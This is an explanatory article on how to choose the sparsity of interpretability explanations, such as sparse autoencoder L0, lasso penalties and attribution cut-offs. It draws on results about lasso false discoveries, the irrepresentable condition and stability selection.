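# Choosing how sparse a model's explanations should be when the true mechanism is unknown

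## What is being chosen, and why can it not simply be tuned?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and simple nonlinear steps. The numbers in those steps are learned in training rather than written by hand, so the finished network comes with no explanation of how it works. Interpretability research tries to supply one. Its explanations are usually sparse, which means they include only a few parts of the computation, such as a handful of words in the input or a few dozen internal components. The analyst decides how few by choosing a penalty, a count or a cut-off, any of which is called a sparsity setting. Because the true mechanism is unknown, the analyst has no correct answer to check that setting against.

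### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the main channel between layers carries 2,304 numbers per token, so an activation there is a point in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The layers contain neurons, which each output a single number.

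Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Ideally, each neuron would stand for only one. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an image classifier in which one neuron fires only for the colour red and another only for a dog's snout. Some real neurons come close to this, but they seem to be rare in large language models.

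Researchers therefore often look for features instead of neurons. A feature is a property or concept that the model itself represents, whether or not any explanation finds it. Elhage and colleagues considered three more precise definitions: any function of the input, any property that a human can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They wrote with the last one in mind but conceded that it is slightly circular. None of the three gives a procedure for counting the features in an actual model, which is a large part of why it is hard to choose how many to look for.

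Most of this work assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. An activation x is then a sum of directions, each scaled by the strength of its feature:

x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its value, which is zero for most features on any one input. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

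Superposition occurs when a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. Using nearly perpendicular directions causes interference, because reading off one feature also picks up a little of the others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest example, which puts two features in one dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and the network stores only the difference h = f₁ − f₂. When only the first feature is active, h is 1; when only the second is active, h is −1. A decoder that assigns positive values to the first feature and negative values to the second makes no mistake in either case. When both are active, which happens with probability p², h is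 0, just as it is when neither is active, so the decoder cannot tell these cases apart. The decoder recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which approaches 1 as p shrinks, whereas a purely linear decoder never recovers more than half.

Superposition helps only when features are rarely active together. Elhage and colleagues saw this in small networks trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, and at 90% it stored all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon.

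Some researchers doubt that this happens in large models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata attributed the polysemantic neurons of an early image model to ordinary, mostly fixable problems. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), presents neurons as sparse units that people can describe concisely. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. If these researchers are right, neurons may be better units for explanations than features recovered by a second network, but an analyst would still have to decide how many neurons to list.

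### How a sparse autoencoder sets the number

If features are directions in superposition, someone has to find the directions. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units of a large dictionary. It has two steps:

z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix E, adds an offset b and applies an activation function σ, which sets most of the results to zero. This gives a list z with one entry for each latent, or unit of the dictionary. Each column of the matrix D is the direction of one latent, and the decoder adds up these columns, weighted by z, to give a reconstruction x̂ of x. A dictionary has many more latents than the activation has dimensions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 latents for Gemma 2 2B, or 32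 per dimension.

Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make a loss small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The first term, averaged over many activations, is the reconstruction error. The second penalises latent activity, with weight λ. Ideally, the columns of D point along the true feature directions w, but a latent is only a candidate for a feature. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input.

There are several ways to control L0, and they differ in what the analyst sets directly.

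- **L1 penalty.** The activation function is a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and S(z) is the sum of the latents' values. The analyst picks λ and finds out the L0 after training. This penalty also falls on the size of active latents, not just on their number. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, show that it makes the autoencoder systematically underestimate how strongly features are active.
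- **TopK.** Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and kept only the k largest latents on each input. L0 is then simply k.
- **BatchTopK.** Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, made the same cut across a whole batch: for n inputs, they kept the n × k largest values wherever these fell. The average stays at k while the count varies by input, in their test from a single latent to more than 80.
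- **JumpReLU.** Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each latent its own learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it pass through unchanged. The penalty counts active latents, so λ again controls L0 indirectly. To compare this method with theirs on Gemma 2 2B at counts of 16, 32 and 64, Bussmann and colleagues had to search for suitable weights and ended up with values from 0.02 down to 0.001.

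Training a JumpReLU autoencoder does not find the right sparsity by itself, even though it learns the thresholds, because λ determines where they settle. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that everyone who trains an SAE must choose a target L0, whichever design they use.

### The same choice in the lasso, attributions and circuits

Statisticians faced this problem long before anyone trained an SAE. Suppose a researcher wants to predict a patient's blood pressure from thousands of genetic measurements, and suspects that only some of them matter. The researcher can use the lasso, a linear regression that minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute coefficients. The penalty sets many coefficients exactly to zero, so the fitted model uses only some of the variables, and a larger λ generally leaves fewer. The researcher would like the selected variables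 to match the support, which is the set of variables whose true coefficients are not zero.

An attribution is a score for how much each input or internal component contributed to one output. If a model classifies a film review as negative, an attribution might give a high score to "tedious" and scores near zero to "the" and "film". Some methods compute these scores by deleting words one at a time and recording the change in the output. Others take gradients, or fit a simple model to the network's behaviour on small variations of the review. Most of these methods score every word, but readers see only the top few or those above a cut-off. The sparsity setting is the number of words shown.

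A circuit explains a behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject, rather than a single output. It is a subset of the model's components and connections said to carry out that behaviour. To test a circuit, researchers switch off the rest of the model, or replace its activity with average values, and check how closely the result matches the full model's behaviour. This match is called faithfulness, a term that also applies to other explanations run or used in place of the model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that about 100 neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on subject–verb agreement, though the number depends on the standard for "enough".

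| Method | Parts of the explanation | Sparsity setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse autoencoder | Latents active on an input | A count k, or a penalty weight λ |
| Lasso | Variables with nonzero coefficients | A penalty weight λ |
| Attribution | Inputs or components shown to the reader | Number of top scores, or a cut-off |
| Circuit | Components and connections kept | Number of connections, or a cut-off |

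### Why held-out data do not settle it

Engineers usually choose a setting by trying several values, scoring each on held-out data, and keeping the best. This works when the score measures what they care about and peaks at some value, but for sparsity both conditions tend to fail.

The sparsity level with the best score need not be the one that reveals the true mechanism. In regression, accuracy on new data usually peaks at some level of sparsity, because extra variables eventually fit noise, but the lasso penalty that predicts best need not select the correct set of variables. For SAEs, the score often keeps improving as more latents are allowed to be active. When Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues ran language models on reconstructed activations, performance approached that of the original models at a high enough L0, the average number of active latents. In some layers of two models, a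 higher L0 did not always help, which they attributed to difficulties in training. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as k, the number of latents kept active, nears the number of dimensions. This is because any n independent directions can be combined to make any point in n dimensions, whatever the directions mean. Circuits have a similar limit, since adding components usually brings a circuit closer to the full model, which is perfectly faithful but explains nothing.

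Tuning for a good fit with few active parts is not enough to find a useful explanation. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case, an autoencoder with an infinitely large dictionary and only one latent active at a time. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a separate latent for each, but it would reveal no structure.

More seriously, fit does not measure whether the parts are the real ones. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with synthetic activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made about 20 features active on each input. They then trained four kinds of SAE with the correct settings, 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAEs explained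 about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 while still explaining about 67% of the variance, which would normally be considered a reasonable fit.

The random directions in this experiment leave out the correlations and hierarchies that real features probably have, so the percentages should not be applied to language models. But the experiment does show that a dictionary can get a respectable reconstruction score while finding almost none of the true features, even at the correct L0. Fit can also rank the candidates in the wrong order. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso constructed a case in which a dictionary of exactly the true features reconstructs worse than an incorrect one when both use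 the same L0 and it is too low. Choosing L0 therefore requires more than comparing fit.

### Three aims that call for different sizes

Those grounds depend on what the explanation is for. People who use these methods want at least three things from them, often without distinguishing between the three.

One is an explanation that a person can read. Human attention is limited, so a reader can use ten highlighted words but not four hundred. Gao and colleagues tried to describe latents with simple patterns of tokens and found that this generally worked best when the dictionary had many latents and few were active at a time. Readability is weak evidence of anything further, though. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real language models while holding either the latents' directions or their firing patterns at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on an automated test of how well descriptions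 matched the latents, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs.

Another aim is an explanation that reproduces the model's behaviour. This usually takes more parts, and the number depends on how much error the analyst will tolerate. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the output of a 16-million-latent autoencoder, the model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) summarises a test on neurons by Tigges and colleagues, in which keeping the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active parts of one model raised its prediction loss by 2.9%, so 320 neurons are enough only if that increase is acceptable. Reproducing the activations well is also different from reproducing the behaviour well. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which an ordinary SAE used 593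 latents on a high-variance direction that barely affected the model's output after the first token, while an SAE trained to preserve the output used two.

The third aim is to identify the features or components that the model actually uses. The right size is then a fact about the model and does not depend on the reader's patience or on how much error is tolerated. Shi and colleagues separate these claims on a scale of evidence. Recovering the feature directions is one level, replacing an activation without changing behaviour is another, and correctly predicting the effects of new interventions is a higher one. Successful replacement does not show that the replacement works the way the original does.

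The aims conflict in practice. Gao and colleagues checked whether single latents could predict 61 known properties, such as the sentiment of a text. As L0 rose, the token-pattern descriptions got worse, while these predictions improved at first and then got worse at high L0. An analyst who wants readable latents would therefore choose a lower L0 than one who is looking for known features. Even the third aim may not determine a single L0. In synthetic tests that Shi and colleagues review, the L0 that gave the most accurate directions differed from the L0 at which latents fired at the right times.

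### Omitted parts and spurious parts

A sparse explanation can be wrong because it leaves out real parts of the mechanism or merges several of them into one. A lasso model may keep only one of two correlated genes when both matter, and a circuit may lack a backup component that takes over only on unusual inputs. In an SAE, "country" and "North America" might share a latent because they often occur together. This merging, called feature mixing, is harder to notice than an omission because the merged latent still fires on inputs that make sense.

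The explanation can also include spurious parts, such as a gene that tracks blood pressure by chance in this sample, a highlighted word that the classifier ignored, or a latent that helps the reconstruction but doesn't correspond to anything the model represents. Allowing more parts generally reduces omissions but adds spurious parts, although in SAEs an L0 that is too high can also cause mixing. Which error is worse depends on the use. For someone checking a model for a hidden harmful behaviour, missing the latent that matters is worse than inspecting a few spurious ones. A biologist with money for three follow-up experiments would rather miss some real genes than spend an experiment on a spurious one.

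## What does the lasso path show about picking one penalty?

Statisticians can count the omitted and spurious parts of a lasso model exactly, because they can simulate data from a known mechanism and can often prove what the method will do with it. They assume that the outcomes follow

y = Xβ + z

where y holds n observed outcomes, X has a row for each observation and a column for each of p variables, β holds the true coefficients and z is noise. The lasso estimates β by finding the coefficients b that minimise

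½‖y − Xb‖² + λ(|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |b_p|)

The lasso selects a variable if its estimated coefficient is not zero. The lasso path is the set of solutions as the penalty λ decreases from a very large value to zero, so picking one penalty means choosing one point on this path.

### How variables enter as the penalty falls

What matters for each variable is how closely its column lines up with the residual, the part of y that the current model does not explain. The measure is the inner product of the two, which is proportional to their correlation when all columns have the same length. Raising a coefficient from zero by a small amount h reduces the squared-error term by about h times this inner product and adds λh to the penalty. The change is therefore worthwhile only if the inner product exceeds λ. (For a negative coefficient, the same holds with the sign reversed.) The path follows from this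 rule:

1. While λ is larger than every variable's inner product with y, all coefficients are zero.
2. When λ falls to the largest inner product, that variable enters. Its coefficient then grows just fast enough to keep its inner product with the residual equal to λ.
3. The residual changes as the coefficient grows, and so do the other variables' inner products. As soon as one of them equals λ, that variable enters too, and from then on the coefficients move together.
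4. A variable whose coefficient returns to zero drops out. At λ = 0 the penalty is gone and the fit is ordinary least squares.

Between these events every coefficient moves along a straight line, so a computer only needs to find the points where the lines change direction. *Least Angle Regression* (Efron, Hastie and colleagues, 2004) used this to find the whole path with about as much computation as one ordinary regression. Its main example has 442 diabetes patients, with ten measurements on each and a score for how far the disease had progressed a year later. Body mass index entered first, followed by one of the blood serum measurements, blood pressure and a second serum measurement, and age came last. An analyst who stopped after four variables would report the first four as the important ones.

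The rule also has a side effect, called shrinkage, that causes most of the problems described below. In least squares, a variable in the model has an inner product of zero with the residual, because the fit already accounts for everything the variable can explain. In the lasso, the inner product has size λ, so part of each selected variable's effect stays in the residual. When the columns are mutually perpendicular and have length one, each lasso coefficient is the least-squares coefficient moved towards zero by λ, or exactly zero if the least-squares coefficient was smaller than λ in size. With a penalty of 3, an effect of 10 becomes 7.

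### Why the penalty that predicts best selects too many variables

In the lasso, a larger penalty λ keeps out more noise variables but also shrinks the real effects more. This shrinkage makes predictions worse, whereas a few noise variables with tiny coefficients hardly affect them, so the λ that predicts best is too small for selecting the right variables.

A calculation with perpendicular columns shows the size of the gap. Suppose one variable has a large effect and 1,000 others have none, with everything in units of the noise in a single least-squares coefficient. Shrinking the real effect by λ adds λ² to the expected squared error, while a noise variable adds error only if its chance inner product with y exceeds λ. The total error is smallest at a λ of about 2.6, where eight or nine noise variables enter the model alongside the real one. A λ of 3.7 would keep out nearly all the noise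 variables, but the expected error would be more than 50% higher. The problem grows with the number of real effects, because shrinking each one adds another λ² to the error. With ten large effects, the best λ for prediction drops to about 1.95, and about 51 noise variables enter the model.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, proved a general version. In their example, all variables are independent except for one correlated pair, and the task is to predict one member of the pair from all the other variables, so only the other member is relevant. They set λ to the value with the lowest expected error on new data, which cross-validation (repeatedly holding out part of the data and scoring predictions on it) can only estimate. As the numbers of observations and variables grow, the probability that the lasso selects the wrong set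 at this λ approaches 1. With a larger λ, the lasso can select the right set.

It is hard to say how much larger without knowing more about the data. One standard approach is to set λ just above the largest inner product that noise alone is likely to produce among p variables. Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen (2010), in *Inference for High-Dimensional Sparse Econometric Models*, give a formula of this kind and point out that it depends on the noise level, which the analyst doesn't know either. The formula also assumes that the number of important variables is small compared with n / log p.

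### The irrepresentable condition

With correlated variables, there may be no good λ to find. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, worked out when the lasso can recover the support, given enough data. Let C₁₁ hold the correlations among the variables with real effects, and C₂₁ the correlations between the irrelevant variables and the real ones. The irrepresentable condition is

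|C₂₁ C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁)| < 1

for every irrelevant variable, where sign(β₁) lists the signs of the real effects as +1 or −1. To check it for one irrelevant variable, regress that variable on the real ones, multiply each resulting coefficient by the sign of the corresponding real effect, and add up the products. The total must lie between −1 and 1. Apart from a technicality about totals that approach 1 in the limit, the condition is both necessary and sufficient when the number of variables is fixed. Meinshausen and Bühlmann arrived at an equivalent condition independently.

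Zhao and Yu's smallest example has three variables and 1,000 observations. The first two are independent and really affect the outcome. The third has no effect of its own but is mostly a blend of the others:

x₃ = ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ + ⅓e

where e is independent noise. If the real effects are 2 and 3, the total for x₃ is ⅔ + ⅔ = 4/3 and the condition fails. The average product of x₃ with the outcome is then ⅔·2 + ⅔·3, or about 3.3, compared with 2 for x₁ and 3 for x₂. The irrelevant variable therefore enters first, and the lasso never drops it again, at any penalty. If the effects are −2 and 3 instead, the total is zero and the lasso can find the right pair.

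The condition quickly becomes harder to meet as more variables have real effects. Zhao and Yu drew random correlation matrices, 1,000 for each combination of total variables and real effects, and checked how often it held. With 32 variables, it held for 83% of the matrices when four variables had real effects but for only 1.3% when 16 did. With 256 variables, 64 of them with real effects, it never held. It failed even though the correlations were typically small. In matrices of this kind, a typical correlation among p variables is about 1/√p, which is 0.18 for 32 variables and 0.06 for 256. Keeping every correlation below 1/(2q − 1), where q is the number of real effects, guarantees that the condition holds, but for ten real effects this limit is about 0.05.

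An analyst can't check the condition itself, because it refers to the true support and to the signs of the true effects.

### Independent variables and strong effects are not enough

*False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* (Su, Bogdan and Candès, 2015) shows that the lasso makes selection errors even without correlated variables or weak effects, which statisticians used to blame for them. The entries of the paper's X are independent normal random numbers, so its columns are correlated only slightly, by chance. Each coefficient is nonzero with probability ε, and n and p grow together with a fixed ratio δ = n/p. The number of true effects is then a fixed fraction of the number of variables, which is called linear sparsity.

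They scored each point on the path by two proportions:

TPP(λ) = true variables selected / all true variables

FDP(λ) = false variables selected / all variables selected

The true positive proportion (TPP) falls when the model omits real effects, and the false discovery proportion (FDP) rises when it includes false variables, which are those whose true coefficient is exactly zero. Because the columns are independent, a false variable is also independent of the outcome, so selecting it is clearly an error.

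Their theorem gives a boundary curve q*. As n and p grow, the probability approaches 1 that every point on the lasso path satisfies FDP ≥ q*(TPP), up to an arbitrarily small error. To compute the curve at a true positive proportion u, first find the largest positive t that solves

{2(1 − ε)[(1 + t²)Φ(−t) − tφ(t)] + ε(1 + t²) − δ} / {ε[(1 + t²)(1 − 2Φ(−t)) + 2tφ(t)]} = (1 − u) / (1 − 2Φ(−t))

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. Call this solution t*. Then

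q*(u) = 2(1 − ε)Φ(−t*) / [2(1 − ε)Φ(−t*) + εu]

The formula for q* is a ratio of counts. A share 1 − ε of the variables have no effect, and each of these is selected with probability 2Φ(−t*), the chance that a standard normal number lies more than t* from zero. The term εu is the share of variables that have a real effect and are selected. The complicated equation gives t*, the strictest threshold at which a proportion u of the real effects are still selected.

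The theorem covers every point on the path at once, except where λ is very close to zero, so it also covers any rule for choosing λ from the data, such as cross-validation or an information criterion. The boundary is the same with or without noise, and stronger effects do not move it. No higher boundary holds for all distributions of effect sizes, because for each point on q* there is a distribution that comes arbitrarily close to it.

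That best case is a mixture of very strong and very weak effects, and most problems are worse. With 1,010 observations and 1,000 variables, 200 of them real, solving the equations gives a minimum FDP of about 2% when the lasso has found half of the real effects, 10% when it has found 80% and 15% when it has found all of them. Su and colleagues simulated this case with 200 equally strong effects. In one run, the FDP had already passed 8% by the time half the effects were in the model, and it was 19% when the last one entered. Over 100 runs:

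- The first false variable entered, on average, when the lasso had found about 32 of the 200 real effects, or 16%. In every run it entered before the lasso had found 44%.
- At least 22 false variables, and in some runs as many as 54, entered before the last real one.
- The FDP at the point where all 200 were in the model averaged 15%.

Ranking the variables by the size of their least-squares coefficients put all 200 real ones at the top with near certainty, so the data contained enough information to avoid the lasso's errors. Those errors come from how the lasso orders the variables, which no choice of λ can change.

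When there are fewer observations than variables, a second limit applies because the lasso never selects more than n variables. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *The Complete Lasso Tradeoff Diagram*, show that this requires (ε/δ)·TPP + FDP ≤ 1. If there are enough real effects, the boundary of this limit crosses q* before TPP reaches 1, and the lasso then misses some real effects at every penalty. In an example from Su and colleagues, with n equal to 30% of p and 15% of the variables real, the lasso can never find more than 68% of the real variables.

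### Shrinkage acts as noise

Su and colleagues trace these errors to shrinkage, and a rough calculation for their simulation shows how it produces them. Scale the columns to length one and consider a penalty low enough for all 200 real variables to be in the model. The lasso has shrunk each of their effects by about λ, and the missing pieces are still in the residual. Since the columns are nearly perpendicular, the pieces add up to a vector of length about λ√200. The column of a variable with no effect points in a random direction among 1,010 dimensions, so its inner product with this leftover is approximately normal with standard deviation

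λ√(200/1010) ≈ 0.45λ

A null variable enters the model when its inner product reaches λ, about 2.25 standard deviations, in either direction. The probability of this is about 2.5%, so about 20 of the 800 null variables enter.

The estimate is somewhat low because the 200 real columns are not exactly perpendicular. Accounting for their chance correlations raises the standard deviation to about 0.50λ and the number of false variables to about 35. The FDP is then 35/235, or about 15%, which agrees with both the simulation and the formula for q*.

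This calculation also explains why stronger effects don't help. The pseudo-noise and the threshold that a null variable has to reach are both proportional to λ, so λ cancels. Stronger effects let all the real variables enter at a larger penalty, but that penalty leaves proportionally more of their effects in the residual. The number of real effects does matter. With 20 instead of 200, the standard deviation would be about 0.14λ, a null variable would have to be seven standard deviations from zero to enter, and practically none would.

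Shrinkage is not quite the whole explanation, though. Su (2017), in *When Is the First Spurious Variable Selected by Sequential Regression Procedures?*, looked at the start of the path and included forward stepwise regression, which adds one variable at a time and refits the selected ones without any shrinkage. It has the same problem. Early on, most of the real effects are still waiting to enter, and they are in the residual as well, where they act as noise in just the same way. With k strong, equal effects, the rank T of the first false variable is approximately given by

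log T ≈ √(2n log p / k) − n/(2k) + log(n / (2p log p))

once k exceeds about n/(2 log p). Below that number the real variables tend to come first. Above it, the first false variable enters earlier and earlier as real effects are added, although one might expect the opposite. For the simulation with 200 effects, the formula gives a rank of about 25, and the observed average was about 33.

Real data are likely to be less favourable than independent columns. Su tested the lasso on HIV genetic sequences from 634 patients, recorded at 463 positions. The correlations between positions were real, but Su generated the outcome artificially from randomly chosen positions with very strong effects. With ten real effects, the first false variable had an average rank of 10.4, close to the ideal of 11. With 25 real effects the average rank was 15.4. With 100 it was 3.7, so the lasso found fewer than three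 real positions, on average, before its first mistake. Independent columns of the same dimensions would have given a rank of about 32.

### What the result does not cover

The trade-off applies when real effects make up a fixed fraction of the variables. It is consistent with older theorems about much sparser signals, which show that the lasso recovers the support exactly if n is larger than about 2k log p and the effects are large enough. With 1,010 observations and 1,000 variables, the limit is about 73 real effects. But this guarantee is asymptotic, and exact recovery can fail at ordinary sample sizes. Su and colleagues simulated 250 observations of 1,000 variables with 18 real effects, just inside the limit. When the lasso had found all 18, an average of 13.4% of its selections were false. Without noise, the average fell to 1.7%, but one run in four still contained a false selection.

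The result does not apply to L0 penalties either. An L0 penalty adds the same amount for each variable in the model, whatever the size of its coefficient, so it does not shrink the coefficients of the variables it keeps. Su and colleagues prove that, if there are fewer real effects than observations and all are equally strong, some L0 penalty drives the FDP to 0 and the TPP to 1 as the effects grow. But Belloni and colleagues note that finding the best L0 model may require a separate regression for every subset of up to n variables, which is computationally impossible for more than a few dozen variables. The lasso became popular because it replaces this search with a problem that computers can solve quickly.

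Refitting the lasso's selected variables by least squares corrects their shrunken coefficients. When Belloni and colleagues approximated the relation between schooling and wages, refitting cut the lasso's typical error from 0.08 to 0.04. But refitting comes after selection, so the false variables that were selected because of shrinkage stay in the model, now with unshrunk coefficients.

A better remedy is to fit the lasso once at a fixed λ and keep only variables whose coefficients exceed a cut-off, rather than ranking variables by order of entry. Hidmi and Weinstein (2026), in *Empirical Bayes Variable Selection with Lasso Statistics in the AMP Framework*, refine this by using all the coefficients to estimate how likely each one is to come from a variable with no effect. In the same setting of independent columns and linear sparsity, they find substantially more real effects at the same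 FDP. They also prove that the best λ for their ranking is the one with the smallest mean squared error, so cross-validation is a sensible way to choose it. This reverses the earlier advice to use a larger λ, because λ now only has to produce good estimates and the cut-off decides how many variables to keep. The analyst still has to choose the cut-off. *Which bridge estimator is optimal for variable selection?* (2017) shows that a cut-off on lasso coefficients beats the plain lasso in this setting but still does not recover the support exactly.

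Some statisticians recommend the lasso only for screening, where it shortens a long list of candidates for a more careful method to examine. An FDP of 15% does little harm there. In *High-dimensional regression in practice*, Wang, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020) compared seven methods in more than 2,300 simulated scenarios and judged the lasso a reasonable compromise between finding real variables and avoiding false ones. They preferred stability selection for keeping false positives low. This method runs the lasso on many random subsamples and keeps the variables that the lasso selects often.

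### Which sparse autoencoders inherit the problem

Rebuilding one activation from a dictionary is a regression. The activation is y, the latents' directions are the columns of X, and each dimension of the activation is one observation. An SAE with an L1 penalty therefore minimises the same kind of objective as the lasso, but it also learns the columns and has to compute the coefficients in a single pass.

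Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues found that these SAEs underestimate latent values, which is the same shrinkage the lasso produces. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured it in a small synthetic model by fixing which latents were active on each input and then readjusting their values to give the best reconstruction. In an SAE with an L1 penalty, the values rose by 22.5% on average, which shows how far the penalty had lowered them. In a TopK SAE with about the same L0, they changed by only 0.05%. As in the lasso, shrinkage can also make irrelevant latents fire, because a latent that corresponds to nothing in the input can reduce the error if its direction happens to overlap with the missing part of the activation.

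The other designs avoid this to different degrees. TopK and BatchTopK have no penalty to cause shrinkage, and JumpReLU uses an L0 penalty. The gated SAEs of Rajamanoharan and colleagues use one calculation to decide which latents are active and another to set their values, and they apply the L1 penalty only to the first. This removes the shrinkage from the values, but the selection still depends on an L1 penalty.

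Su and colleagues proved their guarantee for L0 penalties assuming a known set of columns and an exhaustive search, so removing shrinkage does not extend it to SAEs. A TopK encoder computes one score per latent and keeps the k highest. The closest equivalent in regression is ranking variables by their inner products with y, which Su and colleagues show also mixes real and null variables under linear sparsity. Every active feature adds a little to the scores of the others, and a trained encoder can cancel only some of this interference.

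The statistical results give a rough idea of when the number of active features becomes a problem. Korznikov and colleagues used a dictionary of 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, so n/(2 log p) is about 103. If the directions were random, a lasso given all of them would start to select false ones once more than about 103 features were active at once. Bussmann and colleagues tested L0 values of 16, 32 and 64 on the same model, all below this number, but the analysts chose these settings, and the true number of active features on a typical token could be higher.

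## Can resampling replace the choice of a single penalty?

No rule for picking a single penalty on the lasso path reliably avoids false variables. But many of these variables enter only because of chance correlations in one sample and would be replaced by others in a different sample, while a strong real effect would turn up in both. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2009) bases a method on this difference.

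### How stability selection works

With n observations and p variables, the procedure is:

1. Choose a range of penalties, from one so large that the lasso selects nothing down to some smallest value.
2. Draw half of the observations at random, without replacement.
3. Run the lasso on this half-sample at every penalty in the range and record which variables it selects at each.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 100 times. For each variable and penalty, compute the selection probability, which is the share of half-samples in which the lasso selected that variable.
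5. Keep every variable whose selection probability reaches a cut-off π at some penalty in the range.

A plot of these probabilities against the penalty is called a stability path. The final set need not match any set on the lasso path, because one variable can qualify at a large penalty and another at a small one. This helps when the correct set is not on the lasso path. Meinshausen and Bühlmann estimate that the procedure takes roughly three times as much computing time as ten-fold cross-validation when there are more variables than observations. The same steps work with any selection method that has a sparsity setting, not only the lasso.

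### The bound on false selections

The main attraction of the method is a theorem that limits how many false variables it keeps:

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

Here V is the number of false variables in the final set, and E(V) is its average over repeated draws of the data. The cut-off π must be above ½, and q is the average number of different variables that the lasso selects from a half-sample anywhere in the penalty range. An analyst can fix q directly by following the path on each half-sample until q variables have entered, which determines the smallest penalty. The formula does not include the noise level, which the standard formulas for a single penalty require.

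Take p = 4,088, the number of genes in the experiment described below, and a cut-off of 0.9. Then 2π − 1 is 0.8, and keeping the bound at or below one false selection requires q² ≤ 0.8 × 4,088, or about 3,270. The lasso may therefore select at most 57 genes per half-sample. A lower cut-off or a smaller tolerated error reduces this number:

| Cut-off π | Largest q for at most 1 expected false selection | Largest q for at most 5 |
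| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 28 | 63 |
| 0.75 | 45 | 101 |
| 0.9 | 57 | 127 |

The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the null variables, those with no real effect, are exchangeable: swapping any two of them would not change the probabilities of the lasso's selections, so the lasso is equally likely to select each of them. This holds if the null variables are independent of each other and of everything else, or if they all have the same correlations, but nothing guarantees it in real data. The second assumption is that the lasso does no worse than random guessing at picking out real variables, meaning that the ratio of real to null variables is at least as high among its selections as among all p variables. Together, the assumptions imply that the lasso selects any given null variable from a half-sample with probability at most q/p.

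The rest of the proof splits the data into two halves and considers whether the lasso selects a variable in both. The halves share no observations, so the lasso selects a null variable in both with probability at most (q/p)². If a variable reaches the cut-off π, the lasso misses it in at most a share 1 − π of half-samples. Even if no two misses fall in the same split, they affect at most a share 2(1 − π) of the splits. The lasso therefore selects the variable in both halves of at least a share 2π − 1 of the splits, or 80% for a cut-off of 0.9.

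For a null variable, this share averages at most (q/p)² over repeated draws of the data. Markov's inequality states that the probability that a quantity that is never negative reaches a level c is at most its average divided by c. A null variable therefore passes the cut-off with probability at most (q/p)²/(2π − 1), and adding this up over at most p null variables gives the theorem. In the example, q/p is 1.4%, the probability of selection in both halves is about 1 in 5,100, and the probability of passing is at most about 1 in 4,100. With 4,088 genes, the bound on the expected number of false selections is just under one.

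### The riboflavin experiment

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tried the method on 115 samples of the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, with data on the activity of 4,088 genes and the rate at which the bacteria produced riboflavin (vitamin B2). They picked six genes at random from the 200 most strongly associated with riboflavin production and left their values unchanged. To create variables they knew were irrelevant, they shuffled the values of the other 4,082 genes across the samples. They used the same shuffle for all of these genes, which preserved the correlations among them but broke any link to riboflavin production.

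On the ordinary lasso path, only three of the six real genes stood out from the shuffled ones. With the penalty chosen by cross-validation, the lasso selected 14 shuffled genes. On the stability path, the first four genes to stand out were all real. The randomised lasso, a variant that also varies the penalty randomly from gene to gene, ranked all six real genes ahead of every shuffled one.

This is good evidence that resampling improves the ranking, but the test was easier than most real problems in one respect. The shuffle also broke the correlations between the six real genes and the rest, and the lasso has the most trouble with irrelevant variables that are correlated with relevant ones.

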